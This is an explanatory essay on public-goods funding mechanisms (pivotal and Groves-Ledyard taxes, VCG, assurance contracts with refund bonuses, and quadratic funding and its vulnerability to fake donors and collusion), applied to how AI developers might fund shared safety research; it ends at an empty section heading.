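Raising a proposal by one unit costs the participant q/n + γ((n − 1)/n)(xᵢ − μᵢ). This price is above an equal share, q/n, for participants who propose more than the others' average and below it for those who propose less. These differences cancel, so the individual prices add up to q. Each participant raises its proposal until its marginal benefit equals its price, so the marginal benefits also add up to q, which is Samuelson's condition.

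In the earlier example of a research fund with an efficient size of 36, developers A, B and C gain 6√F, 4√F and 2√F from a fund of size F. If γ is 1/12, their equilibrium proposals are 14, 12 and 10, which add up to 36. A and C each pay about 12.17, and B pays about 11.67. C gains only 12 from the fund, so it ends up slightly worse off, and participation again has to be compulsory.

No proposal is a dominant strategy. If B and C proposed nothing, A's best proposal would be about 10.6 instead of 14. The fund reaches 36 only in the Nash equilibrium, where each developer's proposal is best given the others' proposals. Developers that do not know one another's values would have to find these proposals by trial and error.

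### Laboratory tests of the pivotal mechanism

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran the first well-controlled test of the pivotal mechanism. They put subjects in groups of five or ten, told each subject the project's value to them, which was sometimes negative, and explained the rule. Fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. Thirteen of twenty subjects never reported their true value, as Healy (2005) notes in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*. Misreporting led to larger losses than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they did not establish why subjects misreported.

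Confusion seems to be part of the cause. When Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori gave subjects a payoff table as well as the rule, truthful reports rose from 16% to 47%.

Making honesty a dominant strategy may also be too weak an incentive. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many mechanisms with honest dominant strategies also have other Nash equilibria, some of which lead to the wrong outcome. In the pivotal version of the example, suppose A, B and C all report 0. The purchase fails, yet none of them can gain by changing its report. A would have to report more than 12 to reverse the decision, and would then pay 12 for something worth 9. An honest report of 9 would leave A no better off than a report of 0, so A would not learn from experience to be honest.

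Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested this explanation with pairs of subjects by comparing the pivotal mechanism with a Groves mechanism that has no bad equilibria. In the Groves version, the amount of the good varies continuously, so any false report moves it away from what the liar wants and lowers their payoff. Healy reports that about half of the pairs played the honest equilibrium under the pivotal mechanism, whereas 81% reported truthfully under the Groves version. People are apparently much more likely to be honest when each lie noticeably lowers their payoff.

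### Groves-Ledyard and a comparison of five mechanisms

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested whether people find the equilibrium and whether the size of the penalty matters. They ran four experiments, each with five students from the California Institute of Technology. Every group played 25 paid rounds with a high penalty (γ = 100) and 25 or 26 with a low one (γ = 1), and two groups started with the high penalty. The five subjects in each group had quite different tastes, and one lost money on every unit of the good. The efficient amount of the good was 5.

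| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Individual choices that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |

When the penalty was low, a subject could often miss the equilibrium proposal and lose almost no money. One type of subject, whose equilibrium proposal was −1, chose −2 slightly more often because the two usually paid about the same. Efficiency was still above 90%, partly because the penalties only transfer money between participants. The mechanism can leave people worse off, so all the subjects started with an endowment.

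Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, concluded more broadly from similar experiments that a mechanism can fail in practice even if it satisfies incentive compatibility, voluntary participation and budget balance in theory, because people have to learn to play the equilibrium. They learn more reliably when mistakes are costly.

Healy compared five mechanisms under the same conditions. Four groups of five students played each one for 50 rounds, and each student knew only their own values. An on-screen calculator let them try out choices before committing. The efficient amount was 4.81.

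| Mechanism | What each participant pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | The cost of the units it adds | Too little of the good |
| Proportional tax | An equal share of the cost of all proposals | Too much of the good |
| Groves-Ledyard | An equal share, plus or minus the penalty term | Close to equilibrium; average amount near the efficient one in 35 of 50 rounds |
| Walker | A price that depends on two other participants' proposals | Unstable; often no better for the group than having no public good |
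| VCG | A tax computed from reported values | Most efficient; average amount near the efficient one in 43 of 50 rounds |

Here "near" means that the difference from the efficient amount was not statistically significant.

The VCG mechanism ranked first even though many subjects lied. Only 54% of the reports were fully truthful, and all five subjects told the truth in none of the 200 group rounds. Each subject reported two numbers describing how much they valued different amounts of the good, and many combinations of false numbers led to the same amount of the good as the true ones. Most false reports were close to one of these combinations, so the group could make a good decision without the organiser learning anyone's true values.

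The ranking also depends on how much money the tax wastes. With the values Healy chose, honest reporting would have given the group over 99% of the highest possible payoff, counting the money the students started with. Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions for a project that cost 20, using pairs of subjects who valued it at 9 and 13. Under honest reporting, the subject with the higher value pays a tax of 1, half the pair's combined gain of 2, and the other pays 10 for a project they value at 9. The pivotal mechanism led to the right decision more often, but voluntary contributions more often produced fully efficient outcomes and outcomes in which neither subject lost.

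These experiments used students and small sums. A large company could hire advisers to explain why honest reporting is in its interest, so confusion might matter less among developers. The company could also negotiate with other developers before anyone reports.

### Collusion

A participant cannot gain by lying alone, but two may gain by lying together. Suppose A, B and C value the evaluations at 5, 5 and 1, and would split the cost of 12 equally. Their values total 11, so the purchase should fail. If A alone reports 10, the purchase goes ahead and A gains 1 after paying its share of 4, but A is pivotal and owes a tax of 2. If A and B both report 10, neither is pivotal, because the purchase would go ahead even if one of them had reported honestly. A and B then pay no tax and gain 1 each, while C loses 3.

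Collusion is even more profitable under the simplest version of the tax, where each developer's payment falls by one unit for every unit another adds to its report. In the original example, if A and B each exaggerate by 10, A's payment falls from 5 to −5 and B's from 1 to −9. The outside funder pays the difference, and the rule doesn't limit how much they can exaggerate.

*The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which two subgroups had opposite interests in some decisions. Every subject knew everyone's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. Subjects colluded little when they could not talk to one another, but explicit communication made collusion a danger. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models could easily communicate, though competition law might restrain them.

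### Large groups

The pivotal mechanism runs a surplus only when someone is pivotal, which becomes rare as the group grows. A participant can be pivotal only if their own net value is larger in magnitude than the whole group's. In the original example, A's net value of 5 exceeded the group's 4. Suppose a project costs 4 per person and nobody values it at more than 9, so no individual net value exceeds 5. In a group of a million people with an average net value of 0.01, the total is 10,000, and nobody comes close to changing the decision.

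Green and Laffont had shown that the expected surplus per person shrinks to zero as the group grows. Hellwig proves that the probability that the total surplus is zero also approaches one. The result allows for a common shock that moves everyone's values together, as an accident might for safety research. In the limit of a large group, the organiser can split the cost equally and buy the good whenever the average value exceeds the cost per person.

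Even in a large group, people who value the project at less than their share still lose. Collusion can also remain a problem, because a coalition may be able to change a decision that no single member could. And people who don't expect to affect the outcome have little reason to work out their true value before reporting it. The result helps little with a fund of three developers or twenty states, because each of them could easily be pivotal.

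### Why such taxes are rarely used

Chen and Plott wrote in 1996 that the Groves-Ledyard mechanism had so far existed only on paper. Attiyeh and colleagues tested the pivotal mechanism in experiments and concluded that it did not merit further practical consideration because it had failed to produce truthful reports.

The politics are also difficult. The government would have to bill C for twice what the evaluations are worth to C, and explain to A why A owes more than an equal share. It could not return the surplus without encouraging people to lie. A government with the power to enforce such bills can instead estimate the benefits itself and fund the project through ordinary taxation. Its estimate may be wrong, but people already understand the tax, and the government can set the rate to match the cost.

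Nobody can force states to pay their bills. If A, B and C were countries, C would not sign a treaty that left it 2 worse off. A could offer C 2 to join and still gain 2, but C would then have a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, and the organiser would again have to guess what each country really wants.

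## Voluntary contributions and contracts with refunds

A tax on reported values works only if members who would lose by joining, like C in the 9-5-2 example, have to take part. The alternative is an agreement that everyone signs willingly. According to the Coase theorem, such agreements always succeed when a project is worthwhile and bargaining costs nothing, because members who gain can compensate those who lose. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that this result fails in large groups when each member's value is private.

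Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each member's value is private and independent of the others' values, and the members' payments must cover the cost. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group goes ahead with a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows.

*Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) reached a parallel result for a polluting plant that needs its neighbours' consent. As *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) explains, only the neighbours know how much the pollution harms them. The plant has to pay mildly harmed neighbours enough to stop them from claiming severe harm. In a large neighbourhood, these payments total more than the plant can afford.

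### Why large groups fail

*Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) gives a short proof for the case of two possible values. Suppose each member values a project at either 4 or 1, with equal probability, and the project costs 1.5 per member. The average value is 2.5, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile in a large group. Let Q be the probability that the project goes ahead if a particular member reports 1, and Q + D the probability if that member reports 4, so that D is the effect of one member's report on the probability.

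1. A member with a value of 1 will pay at most Q on average.
2. A member with a value of 4 could report 1 instead, and would give up only a chance D of something worth 4. The organiser can therefore charge this member at most 4D more.
3. Half of the members have each value, so the average payment is at most Q + 2D.
4. The average cost per member is 1.5 × (Q + D/2).
5. The payments cover the cost only if Q is at most 2.5D, which limits the overall chance of going ahead, Q + D/2, to 3D.

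As with the pivotal mechanism, one report seldom changes the decision in a large group, whatever decision rule the organiser picks.

| Members | Largest possible D | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Upper limit on the chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 98.9% | 74% |
| 100 | 8.0% | Over 99.99% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | Over 99.99% | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | Over 99.99% | 0.24% |

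In a group of a million, a member with a value of 4 loses almost nothing by reporting 1. The organiser can then charge each member only about 1, which leaves a third of the cost uncovered.

Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which it is common knowledge that the project is worth its cost, and the probability of going ahead still falls to zero. The failure therefore doesn't require doubt about the project's worth, since members can still disagree about who should pay for it.

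With three members, the limit in this example is 150%, so it rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to an agreement among a handful of developers, but a much stronger one to a voluntary fund meant to collect from thousands of companies that use AI.

### What the result depends on

The theorem requires the cost per member to exceed the lowest possible value. If the project cost 0.9 per member, everyone would accept an equal share and nobody would need to report anything. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, points out that the theorem also assumes a total cost that rises with the number of members. If a set of safety evaluations costs the same however many companies benefit, each company's share shrinks as more join, until a tiny contribution from each covers the cost. The theorem therefore applies best to projects whose cost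 per member stays high as membership grows.

The organiser in the example could remove the problem by making payment compulsory. They could hold a vote, go ahead if at least a sixth of the members said yes, and bill everyone 1.5. Members with a value of 4 would vote yes and those with a value of 1 would vote no, so the decision would be efficient. Ledyard and Palfrey show that a lottery to choose who pays can replace the equal bills, as long as members care only about their average gain. Either way, members with a value of 1 lose 0.5 on average and would leave if they could.

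An outside subsidy also works. If a government or donor gave 0.5 per member, the organiser could charge everyone 1 and always go ahead. But the total subsidy has to grow with the group, so a million members would require half a million.

#### Excluding non-payers

Norman himself studies goods that everyone can use at once but whose owner can restrict access, such as cable television or a database. The organiser can set a fee and admit only those who pay it. In the example, a fee of just over 3 attracts the half of the members who value the project at 4, and in a large group their fees cover the cost. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, the accounts balance, and nobody regrets joining.

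Norman proves that this simple scheme comes close to the best that any voluntary, self-financing mechanism can achieve in a large group. The deciding figure is the most that a single fee could raise per member. If it exceeds the cost per member, the probability of provision approaches one, and if it falls short, the probability approaches zero. (Where members differ in observable ways, the fee can differ too.)

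Exclusion wastes some of the group's possible gain. In this example, turning away the members with a value of 1 loses half of it. A company that runs the scheme for profit generally charges more than it needs to and turns away too many people. For AI safety, a club could limit incident records or test results to paying members, but nonmembers would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

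#### Correlated information

The theorem assumes that a member's own value gives no information about the others' values, which is often implausible. Pesendorfer's example is the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, which simultaneously changed many people's opinions of the plants that emit them. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect on developers.

An organiser can use such links to make lying expensive. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) illustrates this with two people who each value a project at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The project costs 0.9, so it is worthwhile unless both value it at 0. If the values are independent, no voluntary, self-financing scheme can guarantee that every worthwhile project goes ahead.

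Now suppose each person believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value. The organiser attaches a bet to each report. Someone who reports 0 receives 1 if the other person also reports 0, and pays 2 if the other reports 1. Someone who reports 1 receives 1 if the other also reports 1, and pays 2 if the other reports 0. An honest person breaks even on the bet on average. A person who values the project at 1 but reports 0 expects to lose 1 on the bet, which is more than the expected gain of two-thirds from getting the project free. The organiser can then charge 0.6 to each person who reports 1, which covers the cost on average.

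The scheme depends on a person's beliefs revealing their value. Neeman adds a type of person who values the project at 0 but, like those who value it at 1, expects the other person to value it highly. The bets cannot separate these two types, so people who value the project can again free ride by claiming that they don't. In a large group, the probability that the project goes ahead again falls to zero. An example would be a company that has little interest in safety research but expects its rivals to care a great deal about it.

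Weak correlation also requires large bets. If the chance that the other person has the same value were 51% instead of two-thirds, the stakes would have to be about 25 to make lying equally costly, on a project worth at most 1 to anyone. Few people would accept such a bet. Pesendorfer therefore studies schemes in which the neighbours of a plant never have to pay anything, and finds that efficient decisions are still possible in large groups. The solution is to compensate badly affected neighbours only when every neighbour claims to be badly affected, which people who suffer little consider very unlikely. This makes the payments rare, but so large that a plant seems unlikely to honour them. In one version of the model with 999 neighbours, a plant certain to run would have to pay each of them 500 times the harm, and a badly affected neighbour would put the chance of this at 1 in 500.

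Correlation between neighbours alone doesn't help either. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) considers members who know a lot about those close to them and little about the rest. If the rules treat members anonymously, the outcome in a large group hardly depends on anyone's information, and voluntary bargaining fails. The paper cites American oil fields, where owners broadly agreed that running each field as a single operation was efficient. In 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified. This fits the theory, although slow bargaining can have other causes.

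### Assurance contracts

People can have two separate reasons not to contribute to a threshold good such as Bob and Sally's radio station. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. Some residents may stay at home to free ride, since they get a dry house without helping if enough others build the dike. But even residents who would never take advantage of their neighbours may stay at home if they expect too few others to help, because their effort would be wasted.

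An assurance contract avoids the wasted effort because the organiser collects the pledged money only if pledges reach a target. If the mayor makes the contract depend on every resident signing, nobody can free ride, because one refusal stops the work.

But everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, since one more signature would not change the outcome. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria for a group of 25, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, residents who expect the contract to fail will stay away and cause it to fail.

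### The dominant assurance contract

Tabarrok's remedy is to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract misses its target. Suppose a project costs 20 and ten firms each value it at 3. If all ten sign, each pays 2. If any firm refuses, the organiser cancels the project and pays 0.1 to each firm that signed.

The table shows a firm's net gain under this contract and under a variant that needs only eight signatures at a price of 2.5.

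| Other firms that sign | Ten needed: sign | Ten needed: refuse | Eight needed: sign | Eight needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

When the contract needs all ten firms, signing is better in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. Even a firm that expects the others to refuse now has a reason to sign, so pessimism no longer makes the contract fail. All ten sign, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay every depositor in full, which can prevent the bank run that would make the promise expensive to keep.

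The organiser needs very little money to back the promise. If one firm refused by mistake, the bonuses would total 0.9, while the project costs 20. A for-profit organiser could raise the price to just under 3 and keep nearly the whole gain, though Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards each firm's share of the cost.

#### Fewer signatures

With a target of eight, signing is no longer a dominant strategy, because a firm that expects eight others to sign does better by refusing and getting the project without paying. There are 45 ways for exactly eight firms to sign and two to free ride. The project goes ahead in all of them, but nothing determines which two firms stay out. If the firms cannot agree and each decides at random, in equilibrium each signs with a probability of about 59%, and the contract reaches its target only about 15% of the time. Tabarrok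 sets this random equilibrium aside.

Exclusion also solves this problem. If only the firms that signed may use the results, a firm that refuses gets nothing, so signing is a dominant strategy whatever the target.

#### One firm with a low value

Suppose instead that the contract needs all ten firms and one of them values the project at only 1. If the other nine sign, this firm would lose 1 by signing too, so it refuses. The organiser then cancels a project worth 28 that costs 20, and pays out 0.9 in bonuses.

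The organiser could ask for nine signatures at 2.22 each if it knew which firm had the low value. But if all ten firms valued the project at 3, a target of nine would give each of them a reason not to sign, in the hope that the other nine would. The organiser has to choose the target before it knows how many firms will want the project. The same private information is why large groups fail in the theorem.

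### How the contract fits with the theorem

The dominant assurance contract is voluntary and needs no outside money when it succeeds, but this is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. The contract's guarantee of success assumes that the organiser knows every firm's value, while the theorem assumes that only the firms do.

Suppose each firm independently has a 90% chance of valuing the project at 3 and a 10% chance of valuing it at 1. With ten firms, the chance that all of them value it at 3, and therefore sign, is 35%. With a hundred firms and a cost of 200, the chance would be about 0.003%.

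The bonus changes the second figure because a firm with a value of 1 that is almost sure the contract will fail can sign just to collect 0.1. In equilibrium, enough of these firms sign to raise the chance of success to about 9%, and some of them end up paying 2 for something worth 1. The organiser expects to pay out about 8.9 in bonuses and has no profit to set against them, so the higher success rate comes from an outside subsidy.

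Tabarrok also analyses private values and reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose each member's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the project costs nothing. In a large group, a profit-seeking organiser asks about half the members to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time, although the project is always worthwhile. With 101 members, the project is worth about 50 to the group on average, but the formula gives the organiser an expected income of only about 2 after bonuses. With 10,001 members, the figures are about 5,000 and 20. A project with a real cost per member could seldom go ahead on these terms.

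The organiser collects so little because it earns money, on balance, only from the chance that exactly the required number sign. In that case no signer can free ride, since the project would fail if any one of them had not signed. Results improve when members' values are close together, because the organiser can then set a price that nearly everyone accepts and require nearly everyone to sign.

For safety research, the contract therefore suits a small group of similar companies and a project with a known price, such as a common set of evaluations. Tabarrok limits the argument to goods that come in one natural size, like a lighthouse, and an open-ended research programme has no natural size. A developer that cares much less about the project than the others could still block it.

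### Experiments with refund bonuses

Crowdfunding campaigns often use the plain assurance contract. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, later joined by Tabarrok, tested whether bonuses improve it.

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) studies campaigns in which contributors choose how much to pledge and the bonus is proportional to the pledge. Flexible pledges help when firms value the project differently, because a firm with a low value can pledge less instead of refusing. The theory predicts that the campaign always reaches its target and never pays a bonus if the bonus pool is no larger than the project's net value.

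The ten-firm example shows why. The project is worth 30 to the firms together and costs 20, so its net value is 10. If the campaign fails, bonuses of 10% of each pledge would total at most 2. When pledges are well short of 20, any firm can pledge more and collect a larger bonus without having to pay the pledge. As the total approaches 20, the firms together would gain 10 from success but at most 2 from failure, so at least one of them does better by pledging the rest. With a 60% bonus, the total paid out on failure could reach 12, and the firms would have a reason to let the campaign fail. The organiser therefore needs to know roughly what the project is worth to the whole group.

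Cason and Zubrickas tested these predictions in the laboratory, and their *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019) extended the work to donations. Later experiments focused on timing. Many people are willing to contribute if they see others doing so, so a slow start can make a good campaign fail. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) offered the bonus only to early contributors and found it very effective at bringing in early pledges and raising the success rate.

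Cason and colleagues compared fixed and proportional bonuses. According to the abstract for a talk on this work, designs aimed at early contributors nearly doubled the rate of success at very low cost, and they paid for themselves after counting the bonuses from failed campaigns. For the rate to nearly double, the plain contract must have failed in close to half of the campaigns or more, so poor coordination was a serious problem even in a laboratory. A company deciding on a large payment may respond differently, especially if it benefits when a rival pays.

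Contributors can also learn about a project from whether it offers a refund bonus. A bank checks a new venture before lending to it, but crowdfunding has no such intermediary, and backers rely on what the project's creators choose to tell them, as Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024) explains. If a failed campaign would owe 2 in bonuses, an organiser with a 90% chance of success expects to pay 0.2, while one with a 30% chance expects to pay 1.4. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that strong projects are therefore more likely to offer bonuses and that investors can treat the offer as a sign of quality, and they report an experiment that supports this. Donors to safety research also find proposals hard to judge, but a bonus signals only that a campaign is likely to reach its target. A popular project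 can reach its target easily and still produce research of little value.

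## Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding lets contributors decide how large each project should be, whereas a refund bonus helps a campaign reach a target that somebody has already chosen. Contributors don't have to report what a project is worth to them. A sponsor adds money to their voluntary contributions using a formula that favours projects with many contributors. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposes it for sponsors who have money but don't know which public goods people want. Its examples include open-source software, news media and political campaigns.

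### The rule

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The sponsor pays the match, which is the difference between F and what the contributors gave. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

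In the earlier example of a research fund, developers A, B and C gain 6√F, 4√F and 2√F, and the efficient fund is 36. Without a sponsor, A pays 9 and the others pay nothing. Under quadratic funding they contribute 9, 4 and 1, so the fund is (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36. The developers pay 14 of this and the sponsor pays 22.

| Developer | Contribution | Growth of the fund if it adds $1 | Its gain from each extra $1 in the fund | Its gain from adding $1 | Net gain |
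|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $2 | $0.50 | $1 | 27 |
| B | 4 | $3 | $0.33 | $1 | 20 |
| C | 1 | $6 | $0.17 | $1 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | | $1.00 | | 58 |

C receives a sixth of the benefit of another dollar in the fund, so without matching it would ignore the five-sixths that go to A and B. But each dollar C contributes adds six dollars to the fund, so C gains as much from that dollar as the three developers together would gain from one more dollar in the fund. C therefore contributes until that combined gain falls to one dollar.

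The general proof takes three steps. Let S be the sum of all the square roots.

1. An extra dollar from contributor i raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ.
2. The contributor keeps paying until this increase is worth exactly one dollar to them. Their marginal benefit from the project is then √cᵢ/S.
3. These fractions are the contributors' shares of S, so they add up to 1. The marginal benefits therefore also add up to 1, the cost of one more dollar of funding, which is Samuelson's condition.

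Buterin and colleagues also derive the rule from the common attitude among free riders that they would pay more if everyone else did too. When C adds a dollar, the fund grows as if B had also added two dollars and A three, in proportion to the square roots of their contributions. Freedman (2022), in *Spinoza, Leibniz, Kant, and Weyl*, considers every rule that converts each contribution into a weight and the total weight into funding. He concludes that only quadratic funding maximises total benefit.

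In this example, each developer's best contribution is the same whatever the others give, because the developer's benefit depends on √F. With other benefit functions, the best contribution depends on what the others give, so contributors have to guess those amounts or watch the donations come in.

### Who pays for the match

Quadratic funding reaches the efficient amount with voluntary payments, but it isn't budget-balanced, because a sponsor has to add matching funds. All three developers do better than when A paid for everything. Their combined net gain is 58, or 36 after subtracting the match, which is the most any fund could achieve. The sponsor could be a philanthropist, a government or a fund that collects insurance premiums from developers.

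Suppose the organiser instead taxes the three developers equally to pay for the match. An extra dollar from C would add five dollars to the match and 1.67 to C's own tax, so C would rather contribute nothing. If each developer takes its tax into account, A, B and C contribute about 6.9, 1.3 and 0, and the fund falls from 36 to about 14. B and C are then slightly worse off than when they were free riding on A.

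In a large population, each person pays only a tiny share of the tax, but the small effects on each person's contribution add up. Buterin and colleagues estimate that funding could stop when the last dollar is worth about two dollars to the public. They expect much less distortion when each project benefits only a small part of the population, because people who don't benefit cannot contribute less than zero.

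### When the matching pool is fixed

No sponsor can pay an unlimited match. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, points out that the match grows with the number of pairs of contributors, because squaring the sum adds a term for every pair. If everyone gives $1, ten contributors require a match of $90, a hundred require $9,900 and a thousand require $999,000.

In practice, sponsors fix the size of the pool and pay the same fraction of every project's match. If that fraction is α, a project receives

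F = α(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + c₂ + …).

If the sponsor pays half of the match in the developers' example, the developers also contribute less, about 10.5 instead of 14, and the fund comes to about 17.7. In a large group, funding stops when another dollar is worth about 1/α dollars to all the contributors combined. This can still be a large improvement, because with no match, funding from a group of 1,000 similar people would stop when another dollar was worth $1,000 to the group.

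Buterin and colleagues argue that the pool is still divided almost optimally, because every project falls short by the same factor. But Pasquini finds that if the sponsor can pay only a twentieth of the match and everyone gives the same amount, another dollar is worth about $6.90 to the supporters of a project with ten contributors and about $16.80 to the supporters of a project with a hundred. The sponsor could do more good by moving money to the larger project.

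Pasquini looked for these effects in two rounds held in late 2020 by Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software for the Ethereum blockchain. In the main categories, the full match would have cost roughly 12 to 20 times the available pool in the September round and 50 to 120 times in the December round. Donations used up the pools in less than four days. When sponsors enlarged the September pools by 25%, the shortage hardly changed. Where money was scarcest, the estimated value of another dollar varied most between projects, as the theory predicts, though these estimates assume donors behave as in the model.

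*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) proposes paying projects only from the pool, in proportion to what the full rule would give them, and keeping the contributions for the next round. Pasquini argues that this divides the pool optimally. But his proof treats everyone as contributing to every project and requires every project's marginal benefit to exceed the average, which is impossible. A project could also receive less under this scheme than its own supporters gave.

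### Fake contributors

A person who gives 9 to a project under one name attracts no match. If the same person poses as nine donors who each give 1, the project receives 81. Someone who controls the project can therefore turn 9 into 81 at the sponsor's expense. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

A small pool makes the attack less profitable but does not stop it. If the sponsor pays a tenth of each match, the fake donors still turn 9 into 16.2. Buterin and colleagues calculate that a fraudster would need more than ten identities to profit at this rate, but they leave out the direct contributions that the project receives. When these are included, two identities are enough to profit.

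Square-root voting systems have the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines organisations whose members vote with crypto tokens. At one of them, the crypto exchange Uniswap, an attacker could match all the honest votes for about $75,000 by splitting the money between many accounts. Without the square root, the attack would cost about 4,000 times as much.

Making accounts 100 times as expensive makes an attack only ten times less effective. If an account costs c to open, an attacker gets the most votes per dollar by putting another c into each account, which gives 1/(2√c) votes per dollar.

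### Agreements between contributors

Real people can exploit the rule too, by funding each other's projects. Pasquini analyses two people who each run a project and have the same amount to give, say 8. If they fund only their own projects, neither gets a match. If they each give 4 to both projects, each project receives (2 + 2)² = 16, so each person gains 8. But if one secretly puts all 8 into their own project, that person gains about 15.3 and the other loses 4.

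Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement, as does each member of a larger group. Buterin and colleagues describe a cartel of 100 people who each give $1,000, draw $1 million in funding and share it equally. A member who gives nothing ends up $801 better off than one who contributes. Members have less reason to cheat when rounds repeat, because participants can refuse to fund anyone who cheated last time. In the Gitcoin rounds, at least a fifth of the contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated, though some of these teams may simply have valued each other's work.

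A few large developers could make and enforce an agreement more easily than a crowd of strangers. If A, B and C maximised their joint gain, each would contribute 36 and the fund would reach 324, nine times the efficient amount. The developers' combined net gain would rise from 58 to 108, with A and B compensating C. The sponsor would pay the other 216, twice the developers' combined net gain.

Contributors would give the same amounts without any agreement if each cared as much about the others' gains as about its own. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that quadratic funding provides more than the efficient amount of funding whenever contributors care about one another. When the pool is fixed, the excess takes money from other projects. In the paper's example, one project benefits two people and the other benefits one person with many friends. As more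 friends donate, nearly the whole pool goes to the project that benefits only one person.

### Defences and their costs

Buterin and colleagues regard identity checks as essential. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors in Gitcoin's late 2025 rounds needed a minimum score from Passport, a service that estimates whether an account belongs to a unique person. Such checks can also exclude honest donors. If C fails the check in the developers' example, the fund falls to 25 and the total gain, net of the fund's full cost, falls from 36 to 35. If A fails, the fund falls to 9 and the total gain to 27.

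Organisers can also audit small groups that draw large matches and fine those that cheat. Another possibility is to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. A donor who spent 1 against the nine fake donors' project would cut its funding from 9² = 81 to (9 − 1)² = 64. But people could also use this to defund an honest project they disliked.

Identity checks cannot detect real people who act together. For this reason, Gitcoin introduced a variant in late 2023 that discounts donors who appear to be connected. Miller and colleagues call it connection-oriented quadratic funding. Under the ordinary rule each pair of donors creates a match, but here a match comes only from pairs of groups:

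1. The organiser sorts donors into groups. A donor can belong to several, with a weight for each.
2. For each pair of groups, the algorithm adds up the weighted contributions from donors who belong to one group but not the other.
3. It multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. Twice this amount goes towards the project's match.

If A and B are in one group and C is in another, their contributions of 9, 4 and 1 receive a match of 2√(13 × 1), or about 7.2, instead of 22. The fund drops from 36 to about 21. If A and B had acted independently, grouping them would reduce the total gain by about 2 from a possible 36, even before the developers changed their contributions. If all three were in one group, there would be no match, and A would again pay for everything.

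Gitcoin groups donors by the projects they support and sets the weights by how much they give to each. Nine fake donors who give only to one project therefore generate no matching funds among themselves. In an earlier version, fake donors could appear unconnected by giving small amounts to different projects, but the weights make this more expensive.

The discount also reduces the influence of donors who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects are good, as one organiser told Miller and colleagues. This could be a serious problem in safety research, where a small number of experts might all back the same few projects for good reasons.

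Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who had helped run Gitcoin rounds. Six said that ordinary quadratic funding tended to reward popularity, and all eight thought the new version distributed money better. Half worried that the new version gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. By 2025, 32 of the 38 rounds held since the new version was introduced had used it or a blend of it and ordinary quadratic funding, and had distributed about $4 million.

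In the paper's simulations of 25 people in five groups, the new version came closer to the best outcome than the ordinary rule did when people cared about one another, even if the groups did not accurately reflect who cared about whom. However, the simulations covered one project with no limit on the match, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed pool. One author had worked for Gitcoin and another had helped invent quadratic funding, so independent tests would be useful.

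### Results from real rounds

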